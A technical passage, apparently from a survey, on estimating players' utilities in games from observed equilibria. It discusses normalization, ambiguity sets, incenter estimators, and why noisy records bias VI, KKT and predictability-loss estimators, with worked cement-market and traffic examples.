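Players who make mistakes can reveal more about the scale of their utilities than players who always choose the best action. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(utility/τ), where τ measures how erratic they are. If a driver takes the better of two routes 73% of the time, the routes differ in utility by about τ, so knowing τ fixes the scale. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* derives a necessary and sufficient condition for the payoffs to be unique in this setting when they are linear in the parameters. If τ is unknown, the scale is undetermined, because doubling both the utilities and τ leaves behavior unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) therefore assumes that the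 length of the true parameter vector θ is known, and finds that its method still recovers the direction of θ if the assumed length is wrong.

Feik and colleagues point out that a normalization removes only the ambiguity of scale. An estimator can still predict behavior perfectly with the wrong parameters, as the rival formula for firm 1 does in every ordinary month.

### How many smooth functions fit

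Bertsimas and colleagues showed how much the data can leave undetermined, using 250 simulated price pairs. When they used the correct formula, they recovered the true marginal revenue functions, and no other weights fit the data. They then dropped the formula and used the kernel estimator with a Gaussian kernel. The smoothest fit clearly differed from the true function but still explained all 250 pairs exactly, as did a band of other smooth functions.

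The band was wide even though the data were free of noise, the analyst observed the same economic indicator as the firms, and Bertsimas and colleagues required marginal revenue to fall as a firm raised its own price. The normalization fixed each function's value at the lowest observed price. With the rival's price and the indicator held at their values in the median observation, every function also had to cross zero at the firm's price in that observation. Elsewhere, the functions could differ considerably. Because only the indicator varied, the price pairs lie along a single curve, like the cement firms' outputs. More pairs would fill in the curve but provide no information about marginal revenue away from it.

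(The preprint's demand formula probably has a sign wrong. As printed, it makes marginal revenue rise with a firm's own price over most of the range, which the estimator does not allow.)

An analyst who had tried only the correct formula might have reported the slope of marginal revenue with some confidence, since the fit was perfect and no other weights worked, but that confidence would have come from the choice of formula. Leo Breiman called this multiplicity, in which many different functions fit the same data, the Rashomon effect. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest checking a parametric model against the range of functions that fit, which they call an ambiguity set. If the set contains functions that behave very differently from the parametric fit, the analyst should interpret that fit cautiously.

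To compute the set, the analyst keeps the kernel estimator's constraints, including the limit κ on the total slack. The analyst then picks a point x and finds the smallest and largest values that F_i(x) can take, instead of searching for the smoothest function. Repeating this at many points traces the lower and upper edges of the band. With exact data, κ can be zero. Otherwise, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest setting κ to the smallest total slack that the parametric model achieves, a small multiple of it, or a value chosen by cross-validation.

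They describe each of these calculations as a linear program, but the constraints they list do not limit how rough F can be. With a Gaussian kernel, a function can take any values at any finite set of distinct points, so F_i(x) could be arbitrarily large or small at a new point. Ruling this out requires a limit on the norm or enough shape constraints. A limit on the norm is a quadratic constraint, so the problem is no longer a linear program, but it remains convex.

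The earlier example of two roads, where the first took 16 minutes with 6,000 cars and 18 with 8,000, shows how such a limit works. With a Gaussian kernel and c = 0.1, the smoothest fit ĝ has a squared norm of about 352. If we allow squared norms up to R, the possible travel times at traffic level x are

ĝ(x) ± w(x)·√(R − ‖ĝ‖²)

where w(x) is zero at the two observed levels and approaches 1 far from them. Suppose we let R be twice the minimum, so the square root is about 18.8. With 7,000 cars, w is 0.14 and the range is 15.8 to 21.1 minutes. With 10,000 cars, w is 0.66 and the range is −2.1 to 22.7 minutes. The true times are 17 and 20, so both ranges contain the truth, but the second is too wide to be useful. Requiring that travel time never fall as traffic rises would raise its lower end to at least 18 minutes. In this case, one piece of common sense is worth more than the kernel.

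Bertsimas and colleagues computed a narrower band for the congestion curve in Sioux Falls. The traffic there covered many levels of congestion, and the polynomial kernel excludes more irregular curves.

### Choosing small parameters or random behavior

An analyst who needs a single estimate has to add a rule for choosing one. When the unknown is a function, preferring a smooth one is often reasonable. For parametric models, Bertsimas and colleagues mention choosing the smallest θ as one way to break ties, but this rule can be arbitrary. In the month with s = 10 and outputs (4, 1), minimizing b² + c₁² + c₂² gives b = 1.27 and a negative cost for firm 1. If the analyst rules out negative costs, the estimates become b = 1.11, c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 3.33. Recording output in units ten times as large makes b ten times as large too. The same rule then gives costs of 3.78 and 5.85 and a price slope of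 0.69 in the original units, even though the market has not changed. Penalizing the distance from a prior guess is easier to justify, provided the guess is based on outside information.

Waugh and colleagues instead apply their rule to behavior. Of the predictions that pass their regret test, they choose the most random, or highest-entropy, one. This prediction has the lowest worst-case log loss of the set. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the actual outcome falls.

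When Waugh and colleagues solve the dual of their problem, they get, as a by-product, a vector of utility weights for each way a player could deviate. The predicted probability of an outcome falls exponentially with the regret it would cause under these weights. Averaging the vectors gives a single estimate of the utilities. Their method allows some violation of the regret conditions, with a penalty of C per unit, and this limits the sum of the absolute weights to C. They advise setting C at least as high as the sum of the absolute true weights, if the analyst has some idea of that sum.

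The method was tested on a simulated game in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. It came close to its best accuracy after only 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred eventually predicted better, but only after about 10,000 observations. When a highway was added to the game, the method's forecast had a log loss of 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model, about 2.7 for the true behavior, and about 6.8 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. This is good evidence that the method can forecast behavior in a changed game from few data. The tests did not measure the accuracy of the recovered weights, so they don't show whether the method finds the right utilities.

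### The incenter

Cui and colleagues criticize the 2015 estimator for picking a compatible θ without a guiding principle. The compatible set is a cone, and they choose its incenter, the direction whose angle to the nearest edge is largest. They adapted the idea from Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, who developed it for a single decision maker.

Suppose drivers care about minutes and euros, with unknown weights θ₁ and θ₂. One day, they all use a toll road that costs €2 more than the alternative and saves 10 minutes. On another day, they all avoid a toll road that costs €8 more and saves 10 minutes. A minute must then be worth between €0.20 and €0.80. In a plot of θ₁ against θ₂, these limits are two rays from the origin, and the incenter is the ray that bisects the angle between them. On that ray, a minute is worth €0.47.

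Each edge of the cone comes from an observation, so a small error in the data would tilt an edge slightly. The incenter is the direction that remains compatible under the largest tilt of any edge. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel had earlier proposed the circumcenter, which minimizes the largest angle to any compatible direction and so limits the worst-case error. The two centers coincide in two dimensions but can differ a lot in three. If the cone's cross-section is a long thin triangle, the incenter lies toward the thick end and the circumcenter near the middle of the longest side. The incenter can be found by solving a convex problem, whereas the circumcenter requires finding the largest angle from a given direction to the compatible set, which Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove is NP-hard.

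To state that problem for a game, write F(x̂_j; θ)ᵀ(x − x̂_j) as θᵀv_j(x), where v_j(x) is a known vector. The compatible set requires θᵀv_j(x) ≥ 0. The incenter problem is

minimize ‖θ‖ over θ
subject to θᵀv_j(x) ≥ ‖v_j(x)‖ for every x in X_j and every j

The constraint keeps θ at a distance of at least 1 from every edge. The wider the angle between θ and the nearest edge, the shorter θ can be while keeping this distance, so the shortest θ points along the incenter.

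Like the original VI condition, this one stands for infinitely many inequalities when actions are continuous. Cui and colleagues replace it with a loss for each observation,

ℓ_j(θ) = max over x in X_j of [‖v_j(x)‖ − θᵀv_j(x)]

and minimize the average loss plus a penalty on the size of θ. Without the term ‖v_j(x)‖, ℓ_j would be the VI residual. They minimize the total with mirror descent, a generalization of gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

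1. For each observation, it finds the x that attains the maximum under the current θ.
2. It averages the vectors −v_j(x) at these points and adds the gradient of the penalty.
3. It moves θ a short way against the result, measuring distance in a way that suits the set of allowed parameters.

The first step can be difficult because the expression in brackets is convex in x, and maximizing a convex function over many actions is generally hard. For a single decision maker, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues split the maximization into a few easier problems by measuring distance as the largest change in any continuous component of the decision.

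Applying the incenter to continuous games raises a deeper problem. If a player's observed action lies strictly between its limits, that player's marginal utility must be zero. This is an equation in θ, so the compatible set has no interior and the constraint of the incenter problem cannot hold. Cui and colleagues assume a nonempty interior in their theorem, though their loss is still defined without one. However, if every action in an observation is strictly between its limits, F(x̂_j; θ) is zero both at the true parameters and at θ = 0. The two then have the same loss, so the analyst has to rely on a normalization or other prior knowledge to rule out zero.

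The incenter also depends on units. If we measure the drivers' money in cents, the limits become 20 and 80, and the ray halfway between them values a minute at 32 cents instead of 47. Changing units stretches the plot along one axis, which changes the angles.

In simulations with exact equilibria, Cui and colleagues' best method came closer to the true parameters than the 2015 method, an arbitrary compatible vector or a random guess. They ran 50 trials of each game with 500 training observations per trial, and normalized all parameter vectors before comparing them.

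| Game | Mean parameter error, Cui and colleagues | Mean parameter error, best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms choosing prices | 0.663 | 0.979 |
| Three firms choosing quantities | 0.562 | 1.089 |

In the quantity game, the mean error in predicted equilibria also fell, from 3.203 to 1.245. But the estimated parameters were still far from the true ones. If normalizing means scaling to length 1, an error of 0.663 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees between the estimated and true parameters, and 0.562 to about 33 degrees. The figures also come from a version of the method that requires F to be monotone, which is correct prior information that the competing methods did not use. The version without this requirement also outperformed them, but by less, so the incenter explains only part of the improvement.

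Bertsimas and colleagues used their 2015 method on the Sioux Falls road network, with a dual certificate that needs only finitely many constraints. Cui and colleagues did not run the method there, calling it intractable because it would involve infinitely many constraints. Their problem was larger, with 500 observations and separate parameters for each of the 76 links, whereas Bertsimas and colleagues used 20 observations at a time. With a separate set of dual variables for every pair of junctions, 500 observations would require about 6.6 million variables. All trips from the same junction can share one set, which reduces the number to 288,000, though the program would still be large. Cui and colleagues compared their method on Sioux Falls only with random guesses, so it remains unclear which approach works better on road networks.

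### Keeping the whole compatible set

An analyst can also report what all the compatible parameters imply, without choosing among them. In the cement month with s = 10 and outputs (4, 1), requiring nonnegative costs restricts b to 0 < b ≤ 1.11. If demand rises to s = 16, the predicted price is 12 − 5b, so it must lie between 6.44 and 12. The true model gives 7. Total output must rise from 5 to at least 8.6, but the data place no upper limit on it. This forecast is vague, but it depends only on the data and the assumed profit formula. It also shows which further observation would be most useful.

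Here the compatible set follows directly from the observed outputs. When players randomize over a finite list of actions, the analyst must first estimate the probabilities of those actions, and the compatible set may be very sensitive to errors in the estimates. Barbara and colleagues study this problem for two players with n actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1. The players use fixed equilibrium strategies, and the analyst sees independent draws of their actions. The aim is to estimate the compatible set to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. "Within ε" means that every payoff matrix in either the true or the estimated set has a counterpart in the other set whose entries all differ from it by at most ε.

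If the equilibrium is exact, no fixed number of observations is enough in general to recover the set of compatible payoffs. A player who always chooses action B reveals only that B's payoff is at least as high as A's, but if the player chooses A even once in a thousand times, the two payoffs must be equal, because nobody in equilibrium plays an inferior action. To distinguish these cases, the analyst must see A at least once, and a 95% chance of that requires about 3,000 observations. If the player chose A once in a million times, it would take about 3 million.

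Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that each player chooses every action either never or with a probability of at least π. The number of observations required is then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²

The first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use, and the second is the number needed to estimate how often they use them. Halving ε makes the second term four times as large.

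If the players are only in an approximate equilibrium, where each could gain at most a known amount α by deviating, the assumption about π is unnecessary. Choosing a slightly inferior action once in a thousand times costs little on average, so it no longer implies that the two actions pay exactly the same. The required number becomes, apart from constants,

(n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α)

This rate applies when α is below 1/4 and ε is at most about 1/√n. It grows without limit as α approaches zero, which is consistent with the impossibility result for exact equilibria.

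Both rates are minimax optimal, so no method can do better in the worst case, and they hold whether or not one player's gain is the other's loss. A simple procedure achieves them. The analyst counts how often each player chose each action and keeps all payoffs that would make these frequencies an equilibrium, or an α-approximate one. Linear inequalities describe this set of payoffs. To get a single estimate, the analyst can add knowledge, such as that the game is symmetric, or pick a representative of the set, such as its incenter. Barbara and colleagues leave games with infinitely many actions, such as those in which players choose a price or a quantity, to future work.

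## Why noisy observations bias the estimates

If every observation is an exact equilibrium, the compatible set always contains the true parameters, and more data can only shrink it. If the data contain errors, the set may exclude the true parameters, and the estimate can converge to the wrong value as the analyst adds observations.

### Mistakes in the record and mistakes by the players

In the cement market without capacity limits, the equilibrium is (4, 1). Suppose the analyst's data show (4, 1.4). The discrepancy is measurement noise if the firms were in equilibrium and a clerk miscopied firm 2's output. It is behavioral error if firm 2 really produced 1.4, because the firms then played only an approximate equilibrium. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) treat both in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* and warn that an observer can easily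 mistake one for the other.

At the true costs, the recorded profile gives F = (0.4, 0.8). If firm 2 really produced 1.4, each firm could have earned more by producing a little less. If the clerk misrecorded firm 2's output, neither firm faced the marginal profits implied by the record. Firm 1 then appears to have produced too much only because its marginal profit depends on firm 2's output, so in a game one recording error can make several players look mistaken.

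The two kinds of error also call for different forecasts. An analyst who suspects measurement error wants to filter it out and predict the equilibrium. If the firms themselves make mistakes, they will probably make more, and a forecast of their output should allow for that. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues conclude that the forecast should always target what the players will actually do, rational or not, without measurement error.

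The data alone may not show whether errors come from recording mistakes or from firms' mistakes in choosing output. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to demand, both kinds can produce identical data. The analyst then needs outside information, such as a second count of the same output or the known error rate of a traffic sensor.

### Records outside the feasible set

Measurement noise can also produce an infeasible record. Suppose the capped cement firms play their equilibrium, (3, 1.5), but the recorded outputs are (3.2, 1.5), which is more than firm 1's plant can produce. At the true costs, F = (−1.1, 0.2). Firm 2 adds 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 to the VI residual, but firm 1 adds −1.1 × (3.2 − 3) = −0.22, because the nearest feasible output is 3. The residual of an infeasible record can therefore be negative. Here, firm 1's negative term offsets part of firm 2's apparent mistake, and it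 would offset all of it if the analyst lowered firm 1's estimated cost to 0.6.

Bertsimas and colleagues assume that every observation is feasible and suggest cleaning the data first if some aren't. In simulations, Feik and colleagues move each infeasible record to the nearest feasible point. This makes the residual meaningful again, but the errors no longer average zero. If the clerk is equally likely to record firm 1's output of 3 as 3.2 or 2.8, the correction changes 3.2 to 3 and leaves 2.8 alone, so the corrected outputs average 2.9.

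The low records distort the estimate more than that average suggests. A record of 2.8 makes it look as if firm 1 chose to produce less than its limit, which would be optimal only at a cost of 2.9. Minimizing the sum of the slacks then gives an estimate of 2.5, when the true cost is 1. One low record among a hundred exact ones is enough to cause this error, because the exact ones fit equally well at any cost up to 2.5. The earlier winter month, when firm 1 produced below its limit, would keep the estimate at 1, but thirteen low summer records would outweigh it.

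### A single player

Noise also causes bias without constraints. Suppose a single player chooses a number x to maximize the utility sx − θx²/2, so F = θx − s. The true θ is 1, so the best action is x = s. The context s varies between observations and has an average square of 1. The analyst sees s exactly but observes the action with error, as x̂ = s + w. The error w is independent of s, averages zero and has an average square of 0.25, so a typical error is half as large as a typical action.

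With no binding limits, F should be zero, and the analyst chooses the θ that makes the average of F² smallest. (If x had to lie between −M and M for some very large M, the VI residual would be close to M|F|, so minimizing squared residuals would give almost the same answer.) At the recorded action

F = θ(s + w) − s = (θ − 1)s + θw

Since w is independent of s and averages zero, the cross term vanishes when we square and average this, which leaves

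average of F² = (θ − 1)² + 0.25θ²

The first term penalizes a wrong θ, and the second comes from the noise, which θ multiplies. At the true value, θ = 1, the first term is zero and the total is 0.25. Lowering θ slightly adds almost nothing to the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest where 2(θ − 1) + 0.5θ = 0, which gives θ = 0.8 and a total of 0.20. The fitted player's best action is then s/0.8 = 1.25s, so every prediction is 25% too large.

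More data make the analyst more confident in the estimate but do not remove its bias. If s and w are normally distributed, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 records and about 0.004 with 10,000, but in both cases it is centered on the wrong value, 0.8.

Statisticians call this attenuation and have long known it from regressions with errors in the explanatory variable. Minimizing the average of F² amounts to regressing s on x̂, and noise in x̂ shrinks the slope toward zero by the factor

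(average of x²) / (average of x² + average of w²)

which is 1/1.25 here. The bias depends on the square of the noise, so it fades quickly as records improve. If a typical error were a tenth of a typical action instead of half, the estimate would be 0.99.

The choice of norm can also affect the estimate. Suppose s is always 1 or −1 and w is always 0.5 or −0.5, each with equal probability. Minimizing the sum of |F| gives θ = 0.67, minimizing the sum of squares gives 0.8, and minimizing the largest |F| gives the true value, 1. The last result depends on the errors having a limit smaller than the range of s. With normally distributed s and w, all three rules tend to 0.8.

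### The normalization and the bias

The calculation above fixed the coefficient on s at 1 and estimated the one on x. The analyst could equally well write F = x − φs and estimate φ. Since φ = 1/θ, the two formulas describe the same set of possible players. But now

F = s + w − φs = (1 − φ)s + w

and the average of F² is (1 − φ)² + 0.25. No parameter multiplies the noise, so the estimate tends to φ = 1 and the bias is gone.

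In general, we can write F = ax − cs, which predicts an action of c/a for each unit of s. Each of the normalizations from the last section then gives a different answer from the same endless supply of data:

| Normalization | Predicted action when s = 1 (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1.25 |
| a² + c² = 1 | 1.13 |
| a + c = 1 | 1.125 |
| a = 1 | 1 |

All four would give 1 if the data were exact. With noise, the choice of normalization can change the predictions, even when it seems only to set the units.

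The best coefficient to fix depends on which records are noisy. If the actions were exact and the record of s had an error with a mean square of 0.25, setting c = 1 would give the right answer, and setting a = 1 would give predictions 20% too small. If both records had errors of this size, setting c = 1 would give 1.25 and setting a = 1 would give 0.8. The true value lies between them, so an analyst who is unsure about the noise can learn something by trying both.

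Structural economists often instead impose orthogonality conditions, which require the errors in the model's equations to be uncorrelated with outside variables such as s. Here the condition is that sF averages to zero. Since w is unrelated to s, the average of s·x̂ is 1, so the condition becomes θ − 1 = 0 and gives the true value under either normalization. This approach relies on F being zero at the true action, so it would fail if the player were often at a limit.

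### Flattening the utilities of the cement firms

The two formulas for the single player differ by a factor of θ, because θx − s = θ(x − s/θ), where x − s/θ is the gap between the recorded action and the predicted one. An analyst estimating θ therefore minimizes the prediction error multiplied by θ, and can reduce this product by making θ smaller. A smaller θ makes F flatter, which means that the player loses less by missing the best action, so an error of a given size counts for less.

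The same thing happens to the cement firms. Take the market without caps, with the true values b = 1, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 4. Demand is 9 in half of the months and 11 in the rest, and the firms always play the equilibrium. The records of both outputs contain independent errors of 0.2 up or down. The analyst estimates b and the costs by minimizing the average of F₁² + F₂², where

F₁ = b(2x₁ + x₂) − s + c₁
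F₂ = b(x₁ + 2x₂) − s + c₂

The variance of s is 1. The errors in 2x₁ + x₂ and in x₁ + 2x₂ each have a variance of 4 × 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.2. The estimate of b therefore tends to 1/1.2, or 0.83. The cost estimates rise to 2.5 and 5, which keeps F₁ and F₂ at zero on average.

An error of 0.2 is only 5% of firm 1's usual output, yet it lowers the estimate of b by 17% and more than doubles the estimate of firm 1's cost. The bias depends on the size of the errors relative to the month-to-month changes in output, which are small because demand hardly varies. Observing a wider range of demand would therefore reduce the bias, unlike adding more months with the same demand.

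At average demand, the fitted model still predicts the right outputs, 4 and 1. But if demand rises to 16, it predicts 6.4 and 3.4 instead of the true 6 and 3. It also overstates by 20% how much a tax on cement would reduce output. A check against ordinary months could easily miss these errors.

Fixing b at 1 and estimating the coefficient on s instead would also remove the bias here. The analyst could then rescale the results so that the coefficient on s is 1 again, which returns the costs to units of money. This works only because b is the sole unknown that multiplies the outputs. If a firm's own output and its rival's output had separate unknown slopes, fixing one slope would leave the other multiplying a noisy output.

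Feik and colleagues say this kind of flattening made the VI estimator fail in their simulated market of 20 firms. Once the noise passed a certain level, the strong monotonicity constant of the fitted F collapsed, and training on more noisy observations made the predictions worse.

### The inconsistency results

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, study the problem for a single decision maker. They distinguish two properties an estimator can have as the amount of data grows. It is estimation consistent if it converges to the true parameters, assuming that the model is correct and the data can identify them. It is risk consistent if its prediction error converges to the lowest error possible with any parameters in the model. They measure prediction error as the squared distance between the observed action and the nearest action that is optimal under the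 model.

Their Proposition 1 states that neither the VI method of Bertsimas and colleagues nor the KKT method of Keshavarz and colleagues is estimation consistent. The KKT method is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for a constrained optimum. Corollary 2 states that neither method is risk consistent.

The proof is a single counterexample. The decision maker chooses x between 0 and 10 to minimize x² − (θ + s)x. The true θ is 10, and s is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The best action is 5 when s = 0. When s = 20, it would be 15 without the limit, so the decision maker chooses 10. The record is too high or too low by 1, again with equal probability, which gives four equally likely records. The gradient at a record x̂ is 2x̂ − θ − s. Multiplying its size by the distance to the limit toward which the decision maker would want to move gives the VI residual:

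| Context s | Recorded action | VI residual at θ = 10 | VI residual at θ = 9.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 11.0 |
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 9 | 12 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

(The last record's residual is negative because the record is infeasible, but the smallest slack that satisfies the constraint counts as zero.) The sum of squares is 432 at the true value and reaches its minimum, about 430, at θ = 718/73 ≈ 9.84, so the VI estimate converges to 718/73.

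The bias here comes from the limit. It is not the attenuation seen in the earlier examples, because θ does not multiply x. When s = 20, a record of 9 makes the decision maker appear to have stopped short of a limit that was well worth reaching. A lower θ fits this record better, so the estimate falls. A record of 11 does not raise the estimate to offset this, because it fits perfectly at any θ above 2.

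Bertsimas and colleagues exclude infeasible records such as 11, but the estimate here does not depend on that record being infeasible. If it is moved to 10, its slack is still zero and the estimate is still 9.84.

The VI estimate is less than 2% too low. The KKT estimate in the same example is 6.59, which gives a predicted action of about 3.3 when s = 0, where the true action is 5. The lowest possible prediction error is 1, the variance of the noise. The VI estimate has a prediction error of 1.003, and the KKT estimate has one of 2.45.

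The VI bias can also be much larger than in this example. When s = 0, the best action is halfway between the limits, so the records of 4 and 6 get equal weight. Suppose instead that the upper limit were 20 and s were always 0. The record of 4 would then get more weight, because it would be 16 units from the upper limit while the record of 6 would still be 6 units from zero. The estimate would fall to 8.49, a bias of 15%, even though the upper limit would never bind and so would have no effect on behavior.

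The printed proof of Corollary 2 has a gap. It shows that an estimator that finds the true θ also predicts as well as possible, but the corollary needs the converse. The converse holds in this example because θ = 10 is the only value that minimizes prediction error, so an estimator that converges to any other value must predict worse.

A consistent estimator has to work for every model in its class, so both results need only one failure to disprove consistency. The VI and KKT methods can still work in particular cases. Aswani and colleagues give the example of a decision maker who minimizes x² − 2(θ + s)x without constraints and therefore chooses x = θ + s. At an observed decision x̂, the gradient is 2(x̂ − θ − s), which is twice the prediction error. Because there are no constraints, the KKT method minimizes the sum of the squared gradients, so its estimate is the average of x̂ − s, which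 converges to the true θ.

### Players who are only approximately optimal

In *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, Aswani (2017) considers data with both kinds of error. The decision maker tolerates some suboptimality, the analyst wants to know how much, and the records of the decisions are noisy.

In Aswani's example, the decision maker minimizes x² over the interval from −1 to 1 but accepts any action for which x² is within 1 of the minimum. Every feasible action is therefore acceptable, and the decision maker chooses among them uniformly at random. The observed action is the chosen action plus noise drawn uniformly from between −r and r. Aswani proves that the VI and KKT estimates of the tolerance both end up above r/3. The true tolerance is 1, so both estimates are too high whenever r exceeds 3, and the error grows without limit as r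 increases.

The actual estimates are well above this bound. The VI residual of a record x̂ is 2x̂² + 2|x̂|. With r = 3, its average is about 9.8, and the corresponding KKT estimate is about 3.1. Some of the VI error would remain even with exact records. The estimate would then be 1.67, because the residual can exceed the utility that a player actually loses. Most of the rest comes from attributing the clerk's errors to the decision maker.

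Aswani also gives an estimator that separates noise from suboptimality. It treats each record as an acceptable action plus noise, and finds the parameters and the smallest tolerance under which the records are possible. The estimates converge to the true parameters and tolerance if the data can identify them. However, the analyst must know the range of the noise in advance, because assuming a wider range would make the estimated tolerance smaller.

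### What the 2015 guarantees promise

These results may seem to contradict the guarantees of Bertsimas and colleagues, which say that a model that fits the old data well will also fit new data well. But the guarantees concern the residual on new observations, which contain the same kind of noise as the old ones. They do not concern the distance from the estimate to the true parameters. For the single player with F = θx − s, both statements are true at once:

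| Average on new data | Fitted model, θ = 0.8 | True model, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F² at the new record | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Squared distance from the prediction to the new record | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Squared distance from the prediction to the player's action | 0.06 | 0 |

The fitted model has the lower residual on both old and new data, as the guarantee suggests, but it is worse at predicting both the record and the action. The bound on prediction error in the 2015 paper allows for this because it divides the residual by the strong monotonicity constant of the fitted F, which is θ in this example. Flattening F reduces both the residual and this constant. Here the prediction error is |F|/θ, and 0.20/0.8² gives the 0.31 in the table.

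Bertsimas and colleagues also do not propose their main estimator for handling measurement noise. For noisy records of exact equilibria, they describe correcting the data instead, which is harder. Aswani and colleagues show what can go wrong when an analyst uses the main estimator on such records.

When the errors are behavioral, it makes sense to minimize a residual. F(x̂) then describes the marginal utilities the players actually faced, and the residual bounds how much utility they lost by not choosing optimally. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show that minimizing the largest utility loss in the data gives the smallest tolerance δ for which every observed decision is within δ of optimal. This problem is convex if the objective is linear in its parameters.

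Knowing that the errors are behavioral does not remove the bias. If w in the single-player example is the player's own mistake rather than the clerk's, the data are the same, and minimizing squared residuals still gives 0.8. This estimate understates how much the player cares about accuracy. Minimizing the largest residual avoids this bias when the mistakes have a firm upper limit, as in the example where they were always 0.5 in either direction. However, even a rare mistake would distort that estimate too if it were very large.

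## Other measures of fit and how they behave under noise

An estimator that minimizes the VI residual can reduce the effect of errors in the records on the residual by flattening the utilities. The predictability loss prevents this by measuring misfit in units of the actions instead of utility, but it is hard to minimize, particularly in games. The suboptimality loss, which measures how much utility the players could gain by deviating, is a compromise between the VI residual and the predictability loss.

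### The predictability loss

For a given θ, the predictability loss of observation j is the squared distance from the recorded profile to the nearest equilibrium of the fitted game:

min ‖x̂_j − x*‖² over all equilibria x* of the game with parameters θ and context s_j

The estimator picks the θ with the lowest average loss, much as least squares picks the line with the lowest average squared error. Aswani and colleagues proposed it for a single decision maker, whose equilibria are the optimal actions.

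The player from the last section who maximizes sx − θx²/2 shows why this works. The true θ is 1, the record is x̂ = s + w, and minimizing the average of F² gives 0.8. The fitted model predicts the action s/θ, so the average predictability loss is

average of (s + w − s/θ)² = (1 − 1/θ)² + 0.25

The noise adds 0.25 whatever θ is, so the minimum is at the true value.

The same argument works more generally. If the noise averages zero and is independent of the context and the true action, the average loss equals the noise variance plus the average squared distance between the predicted and true actions. Only the second part depends on θ, and the true parameters make it zero. Aswani and colleagues prove that the estimator is estimation consistent under these assumptions if the feasible sets and the set of allowed parameters are closed and bounded, the feasible sets have an interior, and two further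 conditions hold:

- Any other θ predicts different actions in contexts that occur with positive probability.
- For each θ, the optimal action is unique in almost every context.

The second condition excludes utilities such as U = 0, under which every feasible record has zero loss. The predictability loss therefore needs a normalization, like the VI residual.

Aswani and colleagues also prove risk consistency when the objective is strictly convex. Without strict convexity, the predicted action can jump as θ changes. For example, a player who minimizes (θ + s)x over the interval from −1 to 1 switches from x = −1 to x = 1 when θ + s becomes negative. For such problems, they prove a weaker result in which predictions need only be optimal to within a small tolerance.

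An analyst who uses this loss should not adjust infeasible records. In the earlier example, the clerk records the capped firm 1's output as 3.2 or 2.8. These records average 3, so the loss is smallest when the model predicts 3, as it does at the true costs of 1 and 4. If the analyst first lowers 3.2 to the plant's capacity, the cost estimates become 2.7 and 4.1.

### Why it is hard to minimize

The fit is a bilevel problem, in which an outer optimization chooses θ and an inner one computes the actions that θ predicts. Even in the one-player example, the loss is not convex, because (1 − 1/θ)² curves downward once θ exceeds 1.5. The loss can also be flat. The capped firm 1 produces 3 at any cost up to 2.5, so changing its cost estimate within that range does not change the loss.

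Aswani and colleagues prove that minimizing the predictability loss is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. They start from a known NP-hard problem, which is to find three lists a, b and c whose products a_i·b_j·c_k are as close as possible, in squared error, to the entries ψ_ijk of a three-dimensional table. They then construct a decision maker who faces the context (i, j, k) and minimizes (x − a_i·b_j·c_k)², and therefore chooses x = a_i·b_j·c_k. If the recorded action in each context is ψ_ijk, minimizing the predictability loss over a, b and c is the same as solving the table problem.

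This construction multiplies the unknown parameters together, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard when utilities are linear in θ. For linear programs, Aswani and colleagues note only that the fit belongs to a class of bilevel problems that is NP-hard in general. These cases are also slow in practice. In a test with yes-or-no decisions, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues needed 6,192 seconds to fit a model with the predictability loss, compared with 230 seconds with the suboptimality loss.

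Aswani and colleagues offer two algorithms. The first tries every θ on a fine grid. For a fixed θ, finding the optimal action closest to each record is a convex problem, because a dual bound can certify optimality, as in the VI estimator. But with 100 values per parameter, three parameters require a million of these calculations and five require ten billion.

The second algorithm is semiparametric and handles more parameters. It first removes noise by replacing each recorded action with a weighted average of the actions recorded in similar contexts. It then chooses the θ that makes these averages as close to optimal as possible, measured in utility. This is a convex problem if the objective is linear in θ and the constraints are known. The algorithm is also consistent, but the smoothing can require a lot of data. With one context variable, the proven bound on the largest smoothing error falls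 as N^(−1/18), so halving the bound takes 262,144 times as many observations. With more context variables, the bound falls even more slowly.

Smoothing can work well when contexts repeat. In the cement example where demand is always 9 or 11, averaging the records at each level of demand removes the noise as the data grow, and even the VI estimator then recovers b = 1. Averaging would fail if the firms switched between several equilibria at the same demand, because their average is usually not an equilibrium.

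In simulations, Aswani and colleagues compared the grid algorithm with the VI estimator and with Keshavarz and colleagues' KKT estimator. Each test had one unknown parameter and noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is large for actions confined to an interval of length 1 or 2. The table gives the average error in θ with 1,000 observations.

| Objective | True θ | Predictability loss | KKT | VI |
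|---|---|---|---|---|
| (θ + s)x, with x from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.817 | 0.478 |
| x² − (θ + s)x, with x from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.296 |

The predictability loss has an advantage only with a reasonable amount of data. With 30 observations in the second test, its average error was 0.248, slightly worse than the KKT estimator's 0.228. In the first test, the VI estimator did badly partly because it squares the slacks and counts negative ones as zero, so the errors cannot cancel. Averaging the raw residuals, including negative ones, would give an estimate that converges to the true value.

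The semiparametric algorithm also did well in a larger test with 100 unknown parameters and 1,000 observations. Its squared prediction error, after subtracting the noise, was 5.9, compared with 48 for the VI estimator and 302 for the KKT estimator.

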